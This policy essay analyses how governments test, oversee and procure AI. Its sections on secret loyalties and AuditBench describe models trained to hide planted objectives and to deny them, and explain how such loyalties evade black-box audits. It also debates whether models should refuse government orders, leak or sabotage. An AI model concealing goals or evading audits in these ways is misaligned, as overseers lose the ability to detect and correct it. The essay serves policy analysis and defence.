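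Finally, the evaluators report to the developer, which can repair the safeguards, and to the agencies that might need to act. In its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who can join evaluations and comment on them. The public learns less, particularly since CAISI stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

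Classified knowledge therefore matters most for writing the threat model, grading models' answers about weapons, and briefing agencies. Companies can do much of the rest if they want to.

### Do models help people do harm?

In one of AISI's uplift studies, people without a scientific background tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory. AISI reports that the odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the chance of success depends on how many people in the internet group succeeded. If 20% of them had, about 54% of the model group would have succeeded. If only 5% had, about 20% of the model group would have.

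Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out, and a laboratory trial with 153 novices gave a very different result. Of the volunteers with language models, 5.2% (four people) succeeded, compared with 6.6% (five people) of those with only the internet. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first success rate to the second runs from about one-fifth to almost three. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

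AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is only weak evidence that the model helped, because the most determined volunteers may both use the model more and work harder in the lab. On balance, models clearly help amateurs plan dangerous biology, but how much they help amateurs carry it out is uncertain.

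DualChem, a chemistry test, is a less direct measure. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, made it under a research agreement with CAISSI, and the government chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale tested roughly 30 models on them. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

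DualChem has no human participants, so it cannot show whether a novice could use the answers to make anything. It does show that even if alignment proves easy, an obedient model will need a policy for ambiguous questions. If its developer has told it to help whenever a legitimate use exists, it will help a poisoner as well as a chemistry student. A government can tell the developer which procedures worry it most, perhaps without explaining why. DualChem also shows that a government does not have to build every test itself, since Scale did most of the work on this one.

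### What happens after a test?

A test prevents harm only if somebody acts differently because of it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that finding and fixing weaknesses with developers is a key part of its safeguards work. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours shows that some developers have improved their defences, and AISI links such progress to companies' extra layers of training and monitoring. It does not say how much its own tests contributed, and readers cannot work this out because it names neither the models nor the fixes. Companies with reputations to protect would have fixed some of the weaknesses without AISI's tests.

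State tests have a less obvious effect on release decisions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests had found problems with the model's honesty, rather than its usefulness to criminals. In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) reports a much stronger government intervention. After researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department reportedly told the company in June 2026 that it needed export licences for them. However, this account comes from a little-known news site and does not say that the researchers worked for the government.

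The institutes have achieved more by warning defenders. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI announced that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access to them, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. Neither government could delay the release of the weights, but security teams had up to four days' notice before anyone could download them.

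The year's biggest warning came from a company, Anthropic. In April, its model Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected partners early access to the model, and did not need a government test to do so. A hospital might still wonder whether Anthropic was announcing its product's dangers as marketing. AISI, which has nothing to sell, provided a second opinion when it found that the gains were real. The value of that opinion depends on how many organisations would have ignored a warning from Anthropic alone.

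### How much time does a warning buy?

If an open model with the same skills will arrive within months, a closed model's safeguards will soon protect nobody, because attackers will use the open model instead. A critic can fairly ask why a government should spend money on testing the closed one. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers cannot safeguard every model that ever reaches a given level of skill, but argues that good safeguards on the leading models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability and most attackers cannot yet use it.

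Some simple arithmetic shows how long that period could be. Let L be the lag of open models, a the time for which the government has a model before its release, and t the time it takes to test the model and tell defenders. The warning time is then

L + a − t.

If the lag is four months and testing takes one, defenders get four months with a month of early access and three without it. A hospital group that needs six months to replace its exposed equipment couldn't finish in either case, but it could deal with its most vulnerable machines first. If the lag is seven months, defenders get seven months with early access and six without it, so the group could finish either way.

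Early access therefore helps most when the lag is short, but it cannot replace the lag. If an open model led the field, the warning time would be only a − t, and it would be negative if the model came from a foreign developer that had not agreed to early access. The objection would then largely hold against testing safeguards. A government could still test what open models can do, but so could universities and private firms.

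The reply is also stronger for hacking than for biology, because a software company can often distribute a patch within days, whereas a new vaccine usually takes much longer than seven months. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag covers only cyber skills.

### Access by agreement

By May 2026, all five major American AI companies had agreed to let CAISI test models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 deals to fit the new administration's priorities. CAISI still had no permanent basis in law.

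On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, a central part in testing. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models have enough hacking skill to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days (an earlier draft allowed 90) before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also work with the government to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

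The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches. It required the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures could help get systems repaired after a worrying test result, and they would be useful no matter who ran the test.

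Officials finished the framework for early access by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear, since outsiders cannot tell whether a voluntary scheme works without knowing who takes part.

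The choice of trusted partners is another weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that an administration could use this choice against companies it was in conflict with. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was suing to overturn that. A company in that position might hesitate to give the same government its best model.

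Voluntary access can be fragile, as Britain has found. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described reports in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI could still test the models after release, but it would lose its head start and, without the companies' help, have to work through the safeguards as any other customer would.

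### Access by law

The American AI Security Act would legally require AI developers to provide access to their models that is now voluntary. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, its safety tests and their plans for it, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

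None of those dangers depends on misalignment, so the case for the bill would be almost the same if alignment were easy. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The clearance argument is sound for weapons but less convincing for hacking, where good public tests exist. A government could fix the lack of capacity by paying private testers to expand.

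A compulsory review would help most when an American company is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. It would help much less with a model like Kimi K3, whose developer could publish the weights from China. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off American government devices, but criminals could still download them.

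The American AI Security Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the next Congress. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

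If the bill did become law, developers could release any model that the government failed to finish reviewing in time. An NSA with too few qualified staff would therefore have the right to examine models but no practical power to hold them back.

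## Can state experts detect a concentration of power?

The tests described so far cover criminals, foreign attackers and faults in the models, but not a president, a minister or the head of an AI company who uses an obedient model to gain lasting power over everyone else. Technical experts could detect some of these attempts. They would be most useful against a hidden change to a model and least useful against a leader who takes power openly, because everyone can see it and the difficulty is stopping it.

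### Why obedience can make a power grab easier

Taking over a state, or turning it against its own citizens, has always required the cooperation of many people. Officials and soldiers can refuse, leak or resign. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak imagines a tax authority staffed by AI systems that would do none of these things if the government told them to go after its political opponents.

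As an invented example, suppose a plan to concentrate power needs 200 officials, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing or blocking it. The chance that none of them does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If obedient models replace 190 of the officials, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Real officials influence one another, so one resignation may lead to fifty, or fear may keep all 200 quiet. But the plan still becomes safer for its leaders as they need fewer people.

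In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power. They count hidden loyalties to an institution's leaders among the main risk factors.

Obedience also helps investigators. Human conspirators can talk in a corridor and leave no record. Barak argues in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* that a law-abiding AI system would not try to get around transparency rules, and citizens could use freedom-of-information requests to read its prompts and messages. A government that ran on such systems might leave a better record of its abuses than any before it. The record would protect people only if somebody outside the leader's control could read and act on it.

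### Three routes to concentrated power

AI could help a head of government, a dominant company or insiders at a developer gain too much power. Each case would leave different evidence.

| Route | Observable signs | Access needed to see them | Bodies that could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders at a developer | Unexplained changes to training data or model versions; unlogged use of the strongest model; answers that favour one person or group | Training records, internal usage logs, the model itself, confidential interviews with staff | A regulator with legal powers, police, prosecutors |
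| A head of government who replaces staff with obedient systems | Models that answer to a single office; decisions that no longer need human approval; missing logs | Contracts, the models' instructions and their logs, including classified ones | Legislature, courts, audit offices |
| One firm's lasting dominance | A growing gap between the firm's internal and released models; exclusive deals for computing power; customers who cannot switch | Confidential commercial data, comparable tests of rival models | Competition authority, courts |

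Insiders could keep the strongest model to themselves. Rivals, customers and critics find out what a model can do when a company releases it, but if only 20 employees use a model, outsiders may not know that it exists. An inspector would need the company's internal logs to see who was using it and for what, because testing the public version would not reveal this.

Insiders could also release a model that secretly serves them. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, whom they call the principal, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal could be a foreign state, a company or a single executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their paper, explains that the model may act on its loyalty only after a particular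 signal or look for opportunities in every conversation, and that it may take one fixed action or judge for itself what would help its principal most.

Easy alignment would not remove this threat and could make it worse. One of the researchers behind the agenda told a reader that they had in mind scenarios in which developers are fairly good at giving models the goals they want and unintended goals are not a great worry. If ordinary training reliably makes a model loyal to its legitimate users, a dishonest employee with access to the training could use the same methods to make it loyal to someone else.

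Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme on somebody's behalf, though they expect this may change soon. They think simpler hidden triggers are already feasible. So the state would be preparing for the most worrying kind of secret loyalty before anyone has found a case of it.

The closest public example, from July 2025, is ambiguous. Users of xAI's Grok 4 could see it consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to the agenda, xAI called the behaviour unintended and said it arose from the model having information about who had made it. An auditor who found the same pattern in another model would have shown that the model favoured someone, but would still need training records or witnesses to show that somebody had planted the bias.

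The signs are harder to interpret with a head of government, because governments have good reasons to automate. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, which doesn't by itself suggest a coup. It is more worrying if a system takes orders from one person's office, or if its decisions no longer need approval from anyone who could refuse.

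Barak wants people to stay involved in high-stakes decisions without becoming "rubber stamps", and technical staff could test whether officials have become them. Suppose a model recommends which citizens the tax authority should investigate, and an official approves each case. Auditors could add 100 plainly unjustified recommendations to the official's queue. If the official approved 97 of them, the review would provide almost no check on the model. But the auditors would need permission to run the test, and a leader who wanted officials to approve whatever the model recommended would have no reason to give it.

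Much of the other evidence would not be technical. Anyone who reads a newspaper can see a leader ignore court rulings or postpone an election, and an AI institute would add little to what they know.

A company can gradually become dominant without any secret plan. Barak argues that if two companies have models of similar ability, the one that releases its model wins customers and resources, so both have a reason to release. A company that is far ahead loses little by keeping its best model to itself and using it to build the next one. A widening gap between a company's best model and the models it sells is therefore a warning sign, although safety testing can also delay a release.

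Competition authorities already employ some of the people who could measure this gap. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has a data, technology and analytics unit, and the US Federal Trade Commission set up an Office of Technology in 2023. Data scientists and engineers in such units help case lawyers work out which records to demand from a company and how its systems behave. In an AI case, they could check whether customers can switch to a rival model in practice, or whether a contract for computing power shuts competitors out. Competition authorities can also usually compel a company to hand over documents, which AISI cannot do.

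Competition law deals mainly with harm to markets. A firm might gain enormous political influence while keeping its prices low and still having two rivals. A competition authority's engineers could document that influence, and its lawyers could still have no grounds for a case against the firm.

Governments sometimes concentrate power themselves by restricting a dangerous model to a few trusted partners. Barak wants such restrictions to address specific, measurable risks, because broad ones leave the best systems in few hands. An AI institute could help indirectly here, since good tests can show that a restriction is unnecessary or needs to cover only one skill, such as writing attack software.

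### Can auditors find a planted loyalty?

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

That result is encouraging, but it came from a single model, and human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours and was trained not to admit it. The behaviours ranged from obvious ones, such as constant flattery, to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy.

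The agent could question each model freely and, in most versions of the experiment, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to produce many varied prompts. These rates cover all 14 behaviours, so they do not measure how often the agent would find a political loyalty.

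Tools that read or altered the models' internal workings did not beat the best outside tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, the internal tools raised the agent's success rate from about 40% to 47% on average, while the best outside tool reached almost 87%. On the hardest models, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received stronger training against confession, no tool improved the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

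Some tools gave the agent clues that described the behaviour directly, but it often drew the wrong conclusion or followed a false lead. One method meant to make models more honest caused them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent did worse with it than without it. The agent ran on a small model, so a more capable agent or an experienced human might have done better. But the models it audited had received only narrow extra training, which Sheshadri and colleagues warn may make them easier to audit than real ones.

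In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran a small experiment on open models to see whether auditors could detect a model's secret loyalty. Auditors who could only question the model missed the loyalty when they didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when they did. Checks of the training data did flag it.

The two experiments tested different things, so their results on how well outside questioning works may not conflict as much as they seem to. Many of the behaviours in AuditBench show up in ordinary conversation if the auditor asks about enough subjects, whereas a hidden loyalty may show up only under particular conditions. None of the tools in AuditBench gave the agent the training data, so the experiment did not test whether that would have helped.

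For an outside auditor, a clean result from conversations alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. An auditor with training records is better placed but could still miss one. According to the agenda, training data that looks innocent can pass on a trait, and an attacker might split the work between stages so that each looks harmless. Examining the inside of the model is also difficult, because a model that knows a great deal about a president may look much like a model that favours one.

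Kwon and colleagues see one advantage for defenders, which is that a secret loyalty has to serve somebody. Auditors can therefore list likely principals and check whether the model treats any of them differently from similar people or organisations. Testing 50 names in 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations, which an automated system could manage. The check would fail if the real principal was missing from the list, or if the loyalty depended on a password that nobody tried.

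Intelligence agencies could improve the list. They may know which foreign service has recruited someone at an AI company, or which company a hostile state is trying to break into. This is the best argument for government involvement in the audits themselves. It is much stronger for foreign principals than for domestic ones, because few people would want an intelligence agency to keep a list of politicians and executives it suspects of planning a coup.

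False alarms are a serious problem too, because an accusation could ruin an innocent company or help a government to discredit an opponent. Suppose 2% of models have a planted loyalty, an audit catches 58% of them, and it wrongly accuses 5% of the rest. The share of accusations that are correct is

(0.02 × 0.58) / (0.02 × 0.58 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 19%.

About four in five accusations would be false, so auditors who get a positive result should examine training records and question staff before they accuse anyone.

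Private researchers have done much of this work so far. AuditBench came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and Lamerton works at Formation Research, a small organisation. Formation Research says that very few people work on secret loyalties. This may be true, but the group has an interest in saying so because it seeks support for such work. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the market will not fill the gap. In their view, companies have a stronger incentive to prevent outages, which lose them revenue at once, than to prevent tampering with a model, which customers cannot see. They concede that companies' reputations would suffer if somebody discovered the tampering.

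They propose four things that the US government could do:

- have intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies' systems, and pay private specialists to try to corrupt frontier models;
- have NIST write voluntary guidance on protecting models throughout their development;
- create a centre, through the Department of Homeland Security, where companies and security agencies exchange warnings;
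- fund research on detecting tampered models, on secure infrastructure and on monitoring AI systems in use.

The tests of company security most clearly add to what companies would do themselves, because intelligence officers know how foreign services break in. Private laboratories could do most of the research if the government paid for it. None of the four gives anyone the power to demand a company's training records. Without those records, an executive who controls both the training and the internal audit could still hide a loyalty in a model. The American AI Security Act would provide some of this information, since developers would have to tell the NSA how they trained a covered model.

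### Who can check the executive?

The NSA is part of the executive branch. AISI has been closer to the prime minister since July 2026, when it moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary changed its name and purpose in a single announcement. If experts at any of these bodies found that the head of government was building a bureaucracy of loyal AI systems, they would have to report it to people who worked for that head of government. They could leak or resign, but so could other officials, so this is not a reason to have an expert institute.

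Their skills could also help with a power grab. Staff who know how to find a secret loyalty learn much about how to plant one, and staff who test safeguards by breaking them can remove a model's refusals. When a reader raised the worry about planting loyalties in response to the research agenda, one of its contributors agreed that the work could be misused and suggested that researchers could build examples and publish what they learn from them without explaining how they made them. This would keep the methods from outsiders, but it wouldn't prevent misuse by an employer who already has the staff, the examples and the methods.

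How much the institute adds to this danger depends on what the leader could do without it. A president can hire contractors, pressure a developer or use military experts. Closing AISI or CAISI would slow a determined leader only a little, and would remove people who might object. Keeping the institute out of operational work would be more sensible. Its staff would test models for the government but would not build or run systems that watch citizens.

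A separate group of experts would still have to check the government's own use of AI, and there are several places to put it.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American departments, have the best day-to-day access. They know their department's systems, and many of their staff hold clearances. But a president can dismiss them, as Donald Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025, so they are better placed to catch a rogue official than to restrain the president.

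Staff at audit offices are harder to dismiss. The US Government Accountability Office works for Congress, the National Audit Office reports to the British Parliament, and the heads of both serve long fixed terms. Their staff already check departments' claims against records, and auditing AI logs would require similar work. However, they usually investigate after the event, and intelligence agencies can be reluctant to give them access.

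A technical team that served a legislative committee directly could work faster. The committee could summon a minister the next morning, and the legislature could cut off a programme's funding. This works well when the legislature is willing to confront the executive. But a British prime minister normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, and an American president's party often controls at least one house of Congress, so the committee might suppress the team's findings.

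Courts can order a government to disclose records or stop what it is doing, and they can appoint experts to explain the evidence. But judges have to wait for a case. If a model selects a woman's tax return for investigation on political grounds, but she believes an official picked it at random, she will not sue.

An audit office seems the best place for permanent experts, with a duty to report to the legislature and a right to ask a court for records that a department withholds. The experts would need access to the instructions and logs of every important government AI system without asking the department's permission each time. The office would probably need far fewer people than AISI, since it would check how the government uses models and leave testing new ones to others, but it would compete for the same scarce experts. Borrowing staff from an executive institute would be cheaper, but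 they might hesitate to embarrass the government they would soon return to.

Barak points out that legislatures and courts have also been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, and they may be unable to check an executive that works at AI speed. He wants oversight bodies to have strong AI models of their own. A model can read ten million messages, which no human auditor could do, so officials could no longer hide wrongdoing in a mass of documents. Barak thinks operators could also show the model more classified material than they would show any person, because they could erase its memory after each inspection.

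This proposal depends on easy alignment more than almost any other part of the case for state expertise, because an audit office could hardly rely on a monitor whose aims it doubted. Even if alignment is easy, someone might have tampered with the monitor. If the department and its auditors both used a model from the same developer, one planted loyalty could corrupt both the department's work and the audit. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems under test. An audit office would need enough technical staff to follow that advice, even if a model did all the reading.

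### Should models refuse to help?

Developers could also train models to refuse some government orders. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a 2026 dispute over the limits the company set on the use of its models.

Both sides have a good argument. On the Pentagon's side, voters elect the government but not the managers of an AI company. A supplier should not be able to use its terms of sale to forbid something the law allows the armed forces to do. Commanders also have to know in advance what a system will do, and they cannot stop during an operation to discuss a contract. Barak, who works for one of Anthropic's competitors, takes a similar view of the principle, writing that decisions about how government uses AI should come from the democratic process and not from AI labs.

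In Anthropic's favor, a company can normally decide what it sells and for what purpose, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The law is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since Barak himself says that the laws meant to restrain government did not anticipate what AI can do in mass surveillance, identifying anonymous people or automating important decisions. Until legislators update those laws, a supplier's limits may be one of the few obstacles to a use that is legal only because legislators did not foresee it. If the government can punish a company for keeping such limits, other companies will learn not to set them.

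State experts could have settled some of the facts in a dispute like this by testing how often a model refuses lawful military tasks, or whether a narrower limit would prevent the same abuses. They could not have decided who should set the limits. CAISI would not have been a convincing referee either, because it belongs to the same administration as the Pentagon.

Anthropic also tries to build limits into the character of its model, Claude, whose published constitution has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Barak shares the aim but thinks a defence based on the model's character is "doomed to fail". He doesn't want to give AI systems the independence to decide when to leak secrets, and he considers it undemocratic for companies to design them that way. He also doubts they would decide well. A human official can go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news, but a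 model in a classified facility has only the information its users give it, which may not be enough to tell whether it is helping with a routine reorganisation or a coup.

These objections are strong against a model that leaks or sabotages, but weaker against one that only declines to help and openly says so, because its users keep control and can turn to a person instead. Barak's own proposal that government models should put the constitution and other laws above any official's instructions would already require some refusals. The model would still make mistakes. It might refuse to draft a lawful emergency order, or help with an unlawful one that its users had split into routine administrative tasks.

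Refusal has another benefit, which does not depend on the model's wisdom. If a model refuses to help a leader, the leader has to find someone to retrain it or supply another version. The leader then needs a few of the people whom obedient machines had replaced again, and each of them could object. Retraining or replacing the model also creates a contract, a new model version and training records, which an audit office could look for.

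Barak is right that oversight matters more, because a leader who faces no oversight can order the retraining without anyone finding out. But oversight takes time, and a model that refuses the most obvious abuses could give overseers some of that time. A legislature could write those few refusals into law, so that no company decided them alone, and its auditors could test whether the government's models still refused.

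## What expertise does a government need to buy and use AI?

Government departments buy most of their AI for routine work, such as sorting benefit claims, answering letters and choosing tax returns for inspection. Ordinary mistakes in this work can waste money and hurt many people, and easy alignment would prevent only some of those mistakes. An obedient fraud-detection system follows its specification, so it will look for the wrong things if an official describes the task badly.

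The buyer also knows less than the vendor, who has seen how the system fails for other customers. Published test scores help only a little, since a model that does well on exam questions may still misread an agency's scanned claim forms. Leaving a vendor is expensive once a department has trained its staff on the vendor's system and stored its records in that system's format. If a contract has two years to run and moving to a rival would cost £1.2 million, the vendor can charge up to £600,000 a year more than the rival before the department would save money by leaving.

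### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Suppose a vendor offers a benefits agency a tool for flagging fraudulent claims. The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of fraudulent claims, and a specificity of 95%, which means that it leaves 95% of honest claims alone. One claim in a hundred is fraudulent. For 100,000 claims, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
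| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The tool classifies 94,950 claims correctly, so the vendor can truthfully call it 95% accurate. But only 900 of its 5,850 flags are right, which means about 85% of the people it flags are honest. A buyer who saw only "95% accurate" would miss this, and would also miss that a tool that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.

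The vendor's test could hide this without anyone lying. If half the claims in the test were fraudulent, 50 times the rate in the agency's work, about 95% of the same tool's flags would be right (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05)).

The tool may still be worth buying, depending on what the agency does with a flag. If an investigation costs £100 and each fraud it uncovers saves £1,500, checking every flag costs £585,000 and saves £1.35 million. But if the agency stops payments as soon as a flag appears, 4,950 honest claimants lose money they may need for rent.

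A statistician or a good chatbot could work this out in an afternoon, and an obedient chatbot would explain the result honestly to any official who asked. Easy alignment would therefore make some of this expertise easier to get. But the official would still have to think to ask, find out how common fraud is among the agency's claims, and have the authority to change the purchase.

### From specification to exit

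Technical staff can help most before the agency asks for bids, by turning a vague goal into a testable requirement. They could replace "accurate fraud detection" with "at least half of all flags must be right when 1% of claims are fraudulent." A tool with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.1% to meet that requirement, so the tool in the example would fail.

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced its earlier instructions to American agencies on buying AI. The new memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires agencies to bring together officials with expertise in areas such as law, privacy, cybersecurity and procurement, and to test proposed systems as far as practicable. In independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. It should resemble the data the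 system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

Good test data can be hard to get because someone has to establish which claims were fraudulent. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, the agency needs roughly 140 proven frauds. To find that many in a random sample, investigators would have to examine about 14,000 claims. Old investigation files are easier to get, but they cover only claims that officials already found suspicious. A tool that had learned to flag the same kinds of claims would look more accurate on those files than it is.

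OMB requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. It also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet a performance standard before the vendor installs it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. If an update lowered the example tool's specificity by just two points, from 95% to 93%, the agency would flag 1,980 more honest people in every 100,000 claims.

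The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, has made some of these terms more specific in a new clause for language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Contractors must give 30 days' written notice before they add or replace a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). They have seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's performance or its guardrails, and the government may run its own tests and suspend use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. These rights help little unless someone at the agency reruns the tests when a notice arrives. The clause would not cover the fraud tool if the tool were a conventional statistical model.

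Technical staff can also tell lawyers which promises a vendor could be held to. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) told agencies to write "unbiased AI" requirements into new contracts for language models. Lawfare criticised the policy for letting vendors evaluate their own performance. GSA's clause has mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. That wording is less contentious, but an agency would still need its own set of questions and correct answers to show that a vendor had fallen short.

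Once the system is running, somebody has to keep checking it, because changing conditions can make it less accurate even if the model stays the same. If the fraud rate fell to 0.5%, only about 8% of the example tool's flags would be right. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), shows how easily this work can be neglected. Its inspector general examined five high-impact AI systems that help select the agency's work and found no record of data-quality testing for four and no documented impact assessment for two, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had checked the data, and the audit concerned missing records rather than proven errors. But on the internal web page for the database that supplied the systems, the IRS advised users not to rely on the database in place of the original records for operational decisions.

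The IRS already employs data scientists, so a lack of skill does not explain the gaps. Its managers had not prioritized basic data-quality procedures before using the data in these systems. Federal policy requires agencies to stop or pause high-impact AI that does not meet minimum standards, but someone has to check whether it does.

The original contract should also cover how the government can leave. GSA's clause requires contractors to help move government data in standard formats and to delete their copies when the contract ends. If such terms cut the cost of switching in the earlier example from £1.2 million to £400,000, the most the vendor could overcharge would fall from £600,000 a year to £200,000. American agencies may soon need the bargaining power these terms provide. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, said in November 2026 that agencies had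 relied heavily on free trials and discounts that were about to expire, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. He expected federal use of AI to slow as a result.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Two public scandals show what can go wrong when a system does what officials specified. Neither involved a modern language model, and the Australian one hardly involved AI.

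Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the yearly income in people's tax records with the fortnightly income they had reported when claiming benefits. If a person did not supply more detail, the system divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in one half of the year and nothing in the other half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging puts her income at A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights when she was claiming, and the system calculates a debt she does not owe.

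The software did this arithmetic correctly. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

Any competent analyst could have seen that averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and could have measured the error by comparing a few hundred calculated debts with payslips. But officials already had a warning from government lawyers, who had advised in late 2014 that debts calculated this way might not comply with the law. The scheme went ahead without a change in the law, and recipients had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing. In 2023, a royal commission described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

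The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose applications for closer checks, and one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory.

The worst financial harm came after a check, when the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay the full €12,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

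Technical staff could have found the discrimination by changing only the nationality on a set of applications and comparing the scores. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families the authority investigated, although the model might still have selected many of the same people based on other factors, such as income. Removing it would not have changed the €12,000 demand, which came from how the authority and the courts interpreted the law. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own legal advisers, wrote in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not act on the memo.

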